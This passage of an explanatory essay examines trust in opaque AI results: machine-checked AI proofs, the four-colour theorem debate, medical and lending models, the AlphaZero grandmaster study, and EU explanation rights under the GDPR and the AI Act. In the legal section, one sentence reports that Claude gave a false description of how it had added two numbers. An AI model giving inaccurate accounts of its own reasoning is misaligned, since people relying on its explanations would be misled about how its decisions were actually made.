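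So the checkers' reliability supports belief in the theorem. Nobody has to rely on Claude's track record, because the checkers would have rejected a faulty proof no matter how good that record was.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century earlier. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of 1,936 configurations, and used a computer to show that it can't contain any of them. No one could check all of this by hand. According to Yu and Jia, people at the time worried that the program might contain errors, and that a truth nobody could see for themselves might have lost some of its meaning.

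The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians had always expected to be able to survey a proof, meaning to go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. Nobody could survey the part of this proof done by computer. Mathematicians had to rely on evidence that the machine and the program worked properly, much as a physicist relies on evidence that an instrument works. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now contained a theorem known partly by experiment.

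Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician of enormous prestige. At first the Martian publishes ordinary proofs. Later he starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. His colleagues can reconstruct some of these results but not others, and eventually they accept all of them on his word. Tymoczko thought that we have better grounds for relying on computers than the Martians have for relying on their genius, but that both cases replace a proof with an appeal to authority.

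The Martian resembles an AI system that announces a theorem without a proof, so a colleague who doubts him can only ask him again. Alpöge's release includes every step, and a mathematician who doubts the Lean proof can run her own checker or write one. Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem similarly let mathematicians trust a general proof checker instead of Appel and Haken's special-purpose program.

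The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but its correctness doesn't depend on whether they can survey it. On his view, using another method that is just as good at finding errors doesn't change the concept of proof. This seems right about correctness, but it doesn't answer Tymoczko's point about evidence, because a mathematician's confidence in the Riemann hypothesis today does depend on facts about computers. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) describes mathematicians as used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", but for this theorem they rely on a separate instrument that could fail.

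### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to calling Alpöge's release a proof in the full sense. They start from what proofs have done for mathematicians. A proof lets a person believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle she can check the argument herself. To do this, she needs an argument that she can follow and that others can share with her. Until recently, anyone who proved a theorem also had to understand the ideas that made it true, and those ideas helped other people prove more theorems. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. A file that only a machine can follow establishes a result but meets none of these standards.

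De Toffoli and Duede are aware that ordinary published proofs leave gaps, rely on what readers already know and often contain small mistakes. The usual defence is that an expert could, in principle, fill in every step and turn the argument into a formal proof. They accept that this is why formal proofs are widely regarded as the ideal, and suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

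One can reply that truth and insight are separate goods and that a proof may supply either without the other. Hilbert defined a proof without mentioning a reader. The Lean proof supplies truth without insight, while a good picture in a lecture can show why a theorem ought to hold but leave out the hard cases. Another example of the separation came on the same day, when a colleague posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the same hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians could understand and share his argument. But McBurnett reports that about ninety people, with help from AI agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements, along with one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, which means Masullo had assumed what he set out to prove.

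This reply shows that intelligibility doesn't guarantee truth, which De Toffoli and Duede would not dispute, but it doesn't show that insight is optional. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and reflected people's continuing desire to understand it. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise end their certificate by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas. That work would be unnecessary if a formal proof gave mathematicians everything they wanted.

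As a compromise, Yu and Jia propose requiring that every proof have a version for each reader that is short enough for her to check and close enough to the original to satisfy her. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure how much meaning a proof loses when it is shortened, and that some proofs may have no such version.

The dispute makes little difference to someone who needs the theorem as a premise. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime and proved that it always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers that form. A mathematician is now fully entitled to drop the "if" from Miller's result, even though she has no idea why the hypothesis is true. But she cannot take an idea from the proof and use it on a different problem.

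### Premises without a checker

A diagnosis or a forecast comes with no proof that a kernel could check. A computer can sometimes prove facts about the software itself, such as that the bank's scoring system never lowers a score when income rises, but it cannot prove that an applicant will repay. The closest doctors can come to such a check on a diagnosis is a second scan or an operation, which may be expensive or dangerous, and a forecast can only be tested by waiting for the outcome. So a person who relies on such a premise without understanding it can judge it only by the system's track record.

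The pneumonia networks gave good answers to a question the hospital wasn't asking, much like a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A number theorist can often find such a mismatch in Lean by reading a few lines, but to find one, a hospital needs someone who knows how doctors treated the patients in its records.

It can also be hard to say which past cases are similar enough to the current one to count. Suppose a program reads 96% of X-rays correctly, and the patient is twelve years old, has broken the same wrist before and was scanned on a new machine. The program might be right 97% of the time for children, 80% for patients with old fractures and 90% on the new machine, and there may be no records of children with old fractures scanned on that machine. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the record alone doesn't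 determine which rate applies.

Wood and Rebera explain that opacity makes this worse because people who don't know what causes a system's mistakes can't tell which situations it works in, so they can't restrict its use to those situations. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a guard checks the video, he sees that the man has no weapon, and nothing happens. If the same system controls a weapon, it may fire before anyone can check.

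Someone who relies on the program's track record can test it on more groups and monitor its results for signs of decline without understanding the network. But there are far too many possible groups to test them all, and choosing the important ones requires knowledge of the subject. A radiologist would think to test old fractures separately, because healed bone can look broken. Her knowledge of bones would help her decide how far to rely on the program, even though she doesn't understand how it works.

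### Adding what only one person knows

People often have information that a system lacks, and they need to combine it with the system's output. With a theorem this is easy, because a true statement can be put together with any other true statement. Probabilities are harder to combine. Suppose the program gives a 20% chance that a boy's wrist is broken, which is odds of 1 to 4. The doctor presses on the wrist and it hurts in a place that is four times as likely to hurt if there is a break. If this is news to the program, she can multiply the odds:

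1/4 × 4 = 1

The chance of a break is now 50%. But if the hospital's software gave the program a nurse's note about the painful spot, the 20% already accounts for the pain. The doctor is then counting the pain twice, and the right answer is still 20%.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a doctor needs to know what information the program used. A list of its inputs may be enough, without an understanding of its weights. This is harder with images, because nobody lists what a network finds in them. The pneumonia-detection network that Rudin mentions had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays. Hospitals use portable machines mainly for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department. A doctor who raised the network's estimate because her patient was too ill to leave his bed would be counting evidence the network had already used, and she could not have learned this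 from a list of inputs.

The doctor could leave the program's output as it is and ignore what she knows. This may be the best policy if the program is much better than doctors and she rarely has important information that it lacks. But it is a bad policy in unusual cases, where her knowledge is most useful.

### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the doctor follows a reliable program, the program is wrong, and the patient is harmed. The doctor can say she had every reason to believe the program, and the developer can say it performed as promised, since nobody promised it would always be right. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this difficulty. They hold that a reliable process can justify a doctor in *believing* a result but doesn't by itself justify her in *acting* on it, because whether she should act also depends on what the patient wants and what treatment would involve.

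Wood and Rebera add that putting a person in charge doesn't solve the problem if she can't really intervene, whether because she doesn't understand the system well enough or because it acts too fast for her. Wood and Rebera would rely on practical judgment, a trained sensitivity to what matters in a given situation, which they think no set of rules can capture. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers but miss a reason not to attack them, because nobody can train it on every factor that could matter. An officer with good judgment might notice that reason. If she also knows roughly what the system can and can't do, Wood and Rebera think she can use it responsibly without understanding how it works.

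This is persuasive for factors outside the system's task. The officer doesn't need to know how a network recognises a uniform to see that the soldiers are surrendering. It is less persuasive as a way to catch the system's own errors, which people in experiments are often bad at spotting. And if good judgment cannot be put into rules, nobody can fully state its basis either, so by the reliabilist's standard it needs a track record too. Hospitals and armies seldom track how well people do when they overrule a machine.

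It is easier to assign responsibility for the decision to rely on a system than for each result. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium is responsible for measuring the level in the patient's blood, because too much is poisonous, and for stopping the drug if the level rises too far, but not for its unknown mechanism. Similarly, someone at the hospital can be responsible for testing the fracture program on local patients, deciding that doctors should not use it on small children, and checking its results every month. The boy's parents would still have no explanation of what went wrong in his case. The law partly determines what an organisation owes the people it affects.

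### The argument from outcomes

London argues that patients have better outcomes with the more accurate system, whether or not anyone can explain it. An article published in *Minds and Machines* in 2026 argues that concern for outcomes instead favours explainability. One way to support this view is to count errors over time, including those from faults that nobody has found yet.

Take a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a year and can choose between an opaque model that is wrong about 4% of them and a readable one that is wrong about 5%. On the test results alone, the opaque model saves 100 errors a year. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a change in treatment or equipment will make either model go wrong in 1,000 further cases over the year. If staff who can read their model notice the fault after a month, and staff who can't don't notice it at all that year, the expected totals are

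opaque: 400 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 600

readable: 500 + 0.2 × 1,000/12 ≈ 517

The less accurate model does better. With these figures, it does so whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 11%.

These numbers are invented, and a reliabilist can object to the assumption that only people who can read the model would find the fault early, since good monitoring might find it just as fast. That is much more likely for X-rays, where a later scan soon shows who was right, than for mortgages, where the bank waits years to learn of a default. People who can read a model may also still miss its faults, as the original pneumonia team did with the odd results for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

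The argument also gives more support to explanations that help engineers and doctors find faults in a model. If an explanation shown with each score only makes a loan officer follow more wrong scores, the same concern for outcomes is a reason not to show it to her.

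## How people come to understand a machine's result

People have come to understand a few things that machines worked out first, in chess and in number theory. The learners were already among the world's best in their subject, and they still had to work hard. Their experience gives some idea of what a doctor or a loan officer would need in order to understand an algorithm's recommendation.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

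AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. It may therefore rely on ideas that no chess player has had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for such ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They then tried to teach the ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

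When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the network's activations along the chosen line with those along a line it had rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t

Here z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is the corresponding activation for the rejected line. The product v · z measures how strongly a pattern is present, so v represents a pattern that is stronger in AlphaZero's chosen line than in the rejected one. Schut and colleagues call each such v a concept.

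Many of these concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version on positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. Only 2.4% of the candidates passed. Second, they checked whether v was easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27% of the remaining concepts.

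The grandmasters got no description of the concepts. Each first tried a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
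| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5 and retreats it to e3 after a black pawn advances to h6 to drive it away. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were on its original square. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

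Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept, since it had four players and about a dozen puzzles for each. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small because results this spread out imply at least 0.3.

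A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied a random selection of AlphaZero's moves before taking the second test. The players may therefore have learned only to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who already look for strange moves routinely. They did run this comparison on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept, but people may learn differently.

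If the players did learn the concepts, they did so even though nobody has yet been able to put them into words. Schut and colleagues admit it is not clear exactly what the positions for the bishop concept have in common. The players could still predict some of AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which is the first of the five checks for understanding.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

A proof contains all its reasons, so it should be easier to learn from than a chess move. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results by an internal model, and one attracted far more attention than the rest. According to *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), the main theorem of that result is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The theorem also covers large families of related functions called L-functions.

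The full Riemann hypothesis puts the real part at exactly ½, and a quasi-Riemann hypothesis puts it below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 7/8, the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with √x under the full hypothesis. For x = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴ instead of 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mathematicians had never proved any such bound before. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

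Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech were among the number theorists who worked to understand the proof. They were unusually well placed to do so because it uses techniques they had developed for a different problem, a nineteenth-century question about sums built from cubes. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one had none. Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", so an expert who already knows those ideas only has to learn how they fit together.

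The proof is by contradiction. Let β be the furthest right that the zeros reach, and suppose it is greater than 7/8. A function's reciprocal goes to infinity wherever the function is zero, which would force a certain sum to grow at a rate that depends on β. But the model also estimated the sum another way and found that it grows more slowly, so β cannot be greater than 7/8. A number theorist will recognise this kind of argument and know to study the estimates.

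Later papers modified the argument. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the original formulas but varies the lengths of the sums and feeds each new bound back into the proof to get a slightly better one. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) separates the final contradiction from the estimates, so a reader can see exactly what the estimates must establish. Its bound is still above 0.87, so the gain over 7/8 is small. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the method to other number systems.

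Adapting an argument is good evidence of understanding it, but some of this adapting was done with AI. The first of these papers acknowledges help from OpenAI's Codex with drafting and with the search for better bounds, so it is hard to know how much its human author understood. According to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, published on 23 October, Dunn believed that the companion "11/12 manuscript" was correct, but he and others were still trying to find out what made the arguments work and how far the method could go.

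Experts had much less success with the proof of the full hypothesis that followed in November. One, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, wrote that its published outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take the proof seriously.

Other mathematicians used the October theorem without trying to understand it. The paper on the de Bruijn–Newman constant assumes the 7/8 bound and states that its author examined neither the proof nor the Lean code. It then derives that the constant is at most 0.13963. The Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when this constant is zero or less. The proof of the full hypothesis soon made both the 0.13963 bound and the 7/8 bound for the zeta function obsolete, and the constant is now known to be 0. Number theorists can still learn from how the model proved the 7/8 bound.

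### Knowing that every step is right

A mathematician can check every line of a proof and still feel that she has not understood it. In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Avigad (2026) gives this common experience as a reason to think of understanding as a set of abilities to reason mathematically. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another. On this view, someone who understands a proof can see how a person might have found it.

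Avigad gives two proofs of the same theorem. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, as anyone can check by multiplying out

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

This is a complete proof, but it leaves the right-hand side looking like a lucky guess. The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi with i² = −1. The norm of such a number is

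N(a + bi) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

so a sum of two squares is the same thing as a norm. Multiplying two norms gives the norm of the product, which is again a sum of two squares.

The reader of the second proof can use it to find other identities. She might replace i with the square root of −2, which gives norms of the form a² + 2b², and predict that the product of two numbers of that form also has that form. This is correct. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 5² + 2·2². Someone who had only checked the first identity could find the new one by trial and error, but would have no reason to look for it.

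An AI system's result can be easy to check but hard to understand. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) mentions the Jacobian conjecture, which claimed that if a polynomial map is reversible near every point, it is reversible everywhere. In 2026, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. People can verify by hand that the counterexample disproves the conjecture, but it is much harder to see where it came from, and it gives them hardly any idea why the conjecture is false.

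### From the first proof to the right one

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes what has to happen between a machine generating a proof and people understanding it. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds a condition each time the goal proves inadequate. Wrong solutions are worthless, so someone must verify the proof. A correct proof may still baffle everyone, so someone must explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest the explanation and use the ideas in their own work. In the last and slowest stage, the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

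AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the others. Tao predicts that proofs will pile up at every later stage, and the October release already shows signs of this. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of OpenAI's preprints as unreadable and reports that by mid-October the company had withdrawn at least three and corrected twelve. The quasi-Riemann proof got careful readers because it was famous and two experts recognised their own tools in it. Few of the other results will be read as carefully.

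Finding the right proof can involve trying other versions of the first one. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) did this for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by redoing the argument in the number system of Avigad's second proof, with fractions allowed for a and b. It rules out zeros only where the real part is above 599/600, a much weaker bound than 7/8, so it adds little to what people know about zeros and is useful mainly as another way to see how the argument works. Its author supplied the idea, had the model GPT-6.1 Sol write a first proof, and then improved it.

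Tao worries that AI systems will make the explaining stage look finished when it isn't. The spelling and formatting of their proofs are almost flawless, but they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Even if they stop doing that, they may polish the writing too much. When a human author struggles with a step, readers can usually tell from an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and so they know where to slow down. Without these signs, a proof can be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao reproduces a page by Jean Bourgain covered with frustrated notes that Tao wrote when he was young, and says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

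One mathematician's memory is weak evidence, and many students who struggled with Bourgain's papers may have given up. But the worry fits psychologists' finding that people felt they understood a lock or a toilet after reading a clear expert description. A reader who meets no difficulty has little reason to suspect that she couldn't reproduce the argument. Hexagon, a new preprint server, asks contributors how much of their own paper they understand, and their answers may be overconfident in the same way.

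Weinreich thinks that even careful reading is not enough. He argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, so when an AI system writes the paper, they miss the understanding they would have gained by writing it. He points out that Tao's own "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample, published on his blog, was largely a report of AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and who avoids losing both games but learns nothing about chess.

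The cases so far support part of this. Dunn and Radziwiłł could follow the quasi-Riemann proof because they had developed and written up some of its techniques, and the Q[i] paper's author rewrote what GPT-6.1 Sol had drafted. But neither Dunn nor Radziwiłł wrote the quasi-Riemann proof. People seem to need practice producing similar arguments, which they could get without writing every new one. If young mathematicians stop getting that practice, fewer experts may be able to work through the proofs of the 2040s.

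### How AI proofs differ from human ones

Mathematicians often complain that AI proofs are hard to follow, and two studies from 2026 tried to measure how these proofs differ from human ones. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book. They measured how similar two proofs were by dividing the number of earlier results that both cite by the number that at least one cites.

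Proofs from three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 to one another and 0.37 to the human proofs. About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in Euclid. Where Euclid cites a theorem, a model often cites the earlier results used to prove it, which Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". A reader then has to follow many small steps that an experienced person would treat as one.

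Much of this difference is in the level of detail. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same argument as Euclid's and differed only in how finely they divided the steps. Another 27% took a different route, most often where the human proof was long. The only human text in the comparison was Euclid's, in Thomas Heath's translation, which leaves many basic assumptions unstated, while the models had to list everything they used. Judging whether 0.37 is unusually low would require a second human author to compare with Euclid.

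In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared formal proofs from 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with those in Mathlib. If a proof uses the same piece of reasoning five times, its author can prove that piece once as a lemma and cite it afterwards. Aryal calculated how much each proof could be shortened in this way and how much of that reduction its author had already made. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that used no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%.

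Stating an intermediate claim, or lemma, doesn't always help, either. Lemmas lengthened 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. A person uses lemmas to keep a long argument in mind, since she can forget how she proved one and remember only the result, but a lemma that doesn't simplify the argument gives her more to remember.

Aryal also reports that some of his first impressions were wrong. OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use automated tools more, and apart from that they can't be shortened any more than Mathlib's can. Mathlib is also a demanding standard, since its contributors write for reuse, while OpenAI's model only had to finish each proof.

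### Better explanations and results too long to explain

These findings somewhat support the view that better AI writing will eventually make machine results understandable. Software can find and remove repetition and unused lemmas in a proof. AI systems can already write acceptable proofs of new results. Tao describes a test in which referees judged both correctness and exposition. For seven of ten research problems, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. When Claude raised the proven share of zeta zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, two mathematicians at Anthropic condensed its proof into a short note for experts. A concise account was therefore possible, although people had to write it.

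Newer models don't automatically write more like people. In the Euclid study, Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route from the human proof on 34 propositions, far fewer than Opus 4.6, but GPT-6 Astra did so on 161, more than any Opus run. Training models to write explanations that readers rate as clear may also produce the slickness that Tao fears. It would be better to test whether readers can do something new afterwards, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. For example, one group could read an AI-written account of the two-squares theorem and another the bare identity, and both could then try the version with a² + 2b².

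The opposite view is that some results have no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. This is certainly true in one sense. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. If there were a computable formula f(n) such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, a computer could decide whether any statement had a proof by trying every possible proof up to that length. Church and Turing's result rules this out, so no such formula exists, and some short statements have only extremely long proofs.

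This doesn't show that any theorem people care about is like that. The length of the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis would only put an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and first proofs are often far longer than necessary. However, Avigad mentions proofs by computer search that take up terabytes. In 1997, four mathematicians cut the four-colour theorem's list of 1,936 configurations to 633, but the proof still needed a computer, and nobody has found one that a person could check by hand.

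Even so, people can understand much of the four-colour theorem. A student can learn the plan of Appel and Haken's proof in an afternoon, apply it to easier colouring problems, and leave the 633 cases to a machine. She won't know why all the cases work out, and there may be no deeper reason. Dunn's group is looking for a similar plan in the quasi-Riemann proof, and such a plan would be useful even if the estimates stayed long.

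The grandmasters studied a few positions with AlphaZero's continuations and then found more of its moves than before, although nobody could say exactly what the positions had in common. Learning this way might be enough for a radiologist, who could study a program's marks beside later scans until she could tell which marks to trust, but it would not satisfy a mathematician, who has to convince other people. The grandmasters also had decades of practice, and people with less experience might need many more examples.

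## What the law requires people to be told

Few people will study an algorithm's output for as long as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. When a bank refuses someone a mortgage, that person gets a letter and perhaps a few weeks to object. Lawmakers have to decide what the letter must include and what the bank's staff should know before they send it.

The loan officer and the applicant need different information. The officer handles hundreds of cases, so she needs to know what a score of 580 means, how often such scores have been wrong, and which applicants' scores are unreliable because the bank has too few records. To understand why the bank refused him, the applicant needs to know which facts about him the system used, so that he can correct any that are false, and what would have changed the result. If he learns that five recent credit applications lowered his score, he can explain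 that a comparison website sent them all in one afternoon.

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with people in the officer's position, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, with people in the applicant's.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that computers make alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, including when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

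A company that calculates scores might escape these duties by saying that it makes no decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after getting negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to name the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions.

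The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave OQ unable to get an explanation from either company. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA does not have to explain one. The lender cannot explain the score because SCHUFA never told the lender how it calculated it.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A score that a loan officer uses as a premise can therefore also be, in law, a decision about the applicant. This remains true if an employee signs each refusal but nearly always follows the score.

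The Court did not say what percentage counts as "drawing strongly" on a score, and how often staff agree with the score would be a poor measure. Evaluators in the MIT Solve experiment often agreed with the AI without having seen its recommendations. A bank whose officers refuse 95% of low scorers might have refused many of them anyway. To find out how much the score matters, the bank could have some officers decide without it.

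### The phone contract

The SCHUFA ruling settled who owes an explanation but not what it has to contain. The Court considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that rated her credit as very good.

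In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this explanation broke the law, but the agency told her nothing more. CK went back to court to have the ruling enforced, and the judges asked an expert what she needed to be told. The expert listed the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value (every age from 30 to 35, say). The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

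The CJEU required the agency to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. But the agency cannot refuse to give an explanation on the ground that its calculations are too complicated. It also has to explain why the assessment that lost her the contract differed from the good score it sent her.

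The Court reasoned that people cannot use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It described Article 15 as giving "a genuine right to an explanation". Lawyers had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained such a right, and Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, were among those who had denied that it did.

CK also wanted to check what the agency told her. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it now has to give the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was incompatible with the GDPR. This arrangement lets CK get an explanation she can follow, while an expert working for the court can compare it with the formula.

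### Which explanations could meet the standard

The bank in the earlier example gives an applicant 40 points for having neither a good income nor long tenure, 60 for a good income alone, 50 for long tenure alone and 90 for both. It requires 65 points, so it refuses an applicant with a good income and short tenure, who scores 60. Several standard methods could supply the explanation in his letter.

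| Method | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| SHAP, comparing him with someone who has neither advantage | Income +20, tenure 0 |
| SHAP, comparing him with the average applicant | Income +12.5, tenure −12.5 |
| Counterfactual | With long tenure you would have scored 90, and we would have approved you |
| The whole model | Neither 40, income alone 60, tenure alone 50, both 90 |

All four are correct, but the first would probably convince him that his tenure didn't matter, even though long tenure would have added 30 points and got him the loan. The second at least shows that short tenure counted against him, but he could not work out from it how much he would gain by staying in his job.

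The counterfactual comes closest to what the CJEU suggested. According to the judgment and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. One counterfactual may not always be enough, because it reveals little of the general procedure and may leave out data that the system used.

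The words "actually applied" are particularly hard to satisfy with LIME, because its formula only imitates the one the bank used. A bank that relied on LIME would need to show that the imitation closely matches its own formula for cases similar to this applicant's, and tell him where it stops matching. Asking a language model to explain its own recommendation would be riskier still, because the explanation could be false, as Claude's was when it described how it had added two numbers.

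This bank's model has only four numbers, so the bank could send the whole model. The Court objected to *complex* formulas, so a short table with a sentence of explanation should satisfy it. This gives lenders a legal reason, in addition to Rudin's argument, to try a readable model first.

A correct answer may still be useless for planning. The expert said that the data used in CK's score might include her date of birth, sex and address. If the agency told her that a man of her age would have got the contract, she could do nothing to improve her score, but she would have strong grounds to complain.

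### What the AI Act adds

In the AI Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Under Article 13, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions on matters such as the system's accuracy and when it may go wrong. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide from the aai-institute, identifies several parts of the article that explanation methods could help satisfy. But the instructions must cover a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the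 article doesn't oblige every provider to build in a tool like SHAP.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, and overrule or stop it. A good account of the system's track record and limits could enable the loan officer to do much of this. Showing her a persuasive reason beside every score might work against the article's purpose, since in several experiments such reasons made people follow wrong advice more often.

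These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. Less than a week before the first date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed both, as White & Case describe in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The wider package also proposes changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the amendment took effect.

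Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

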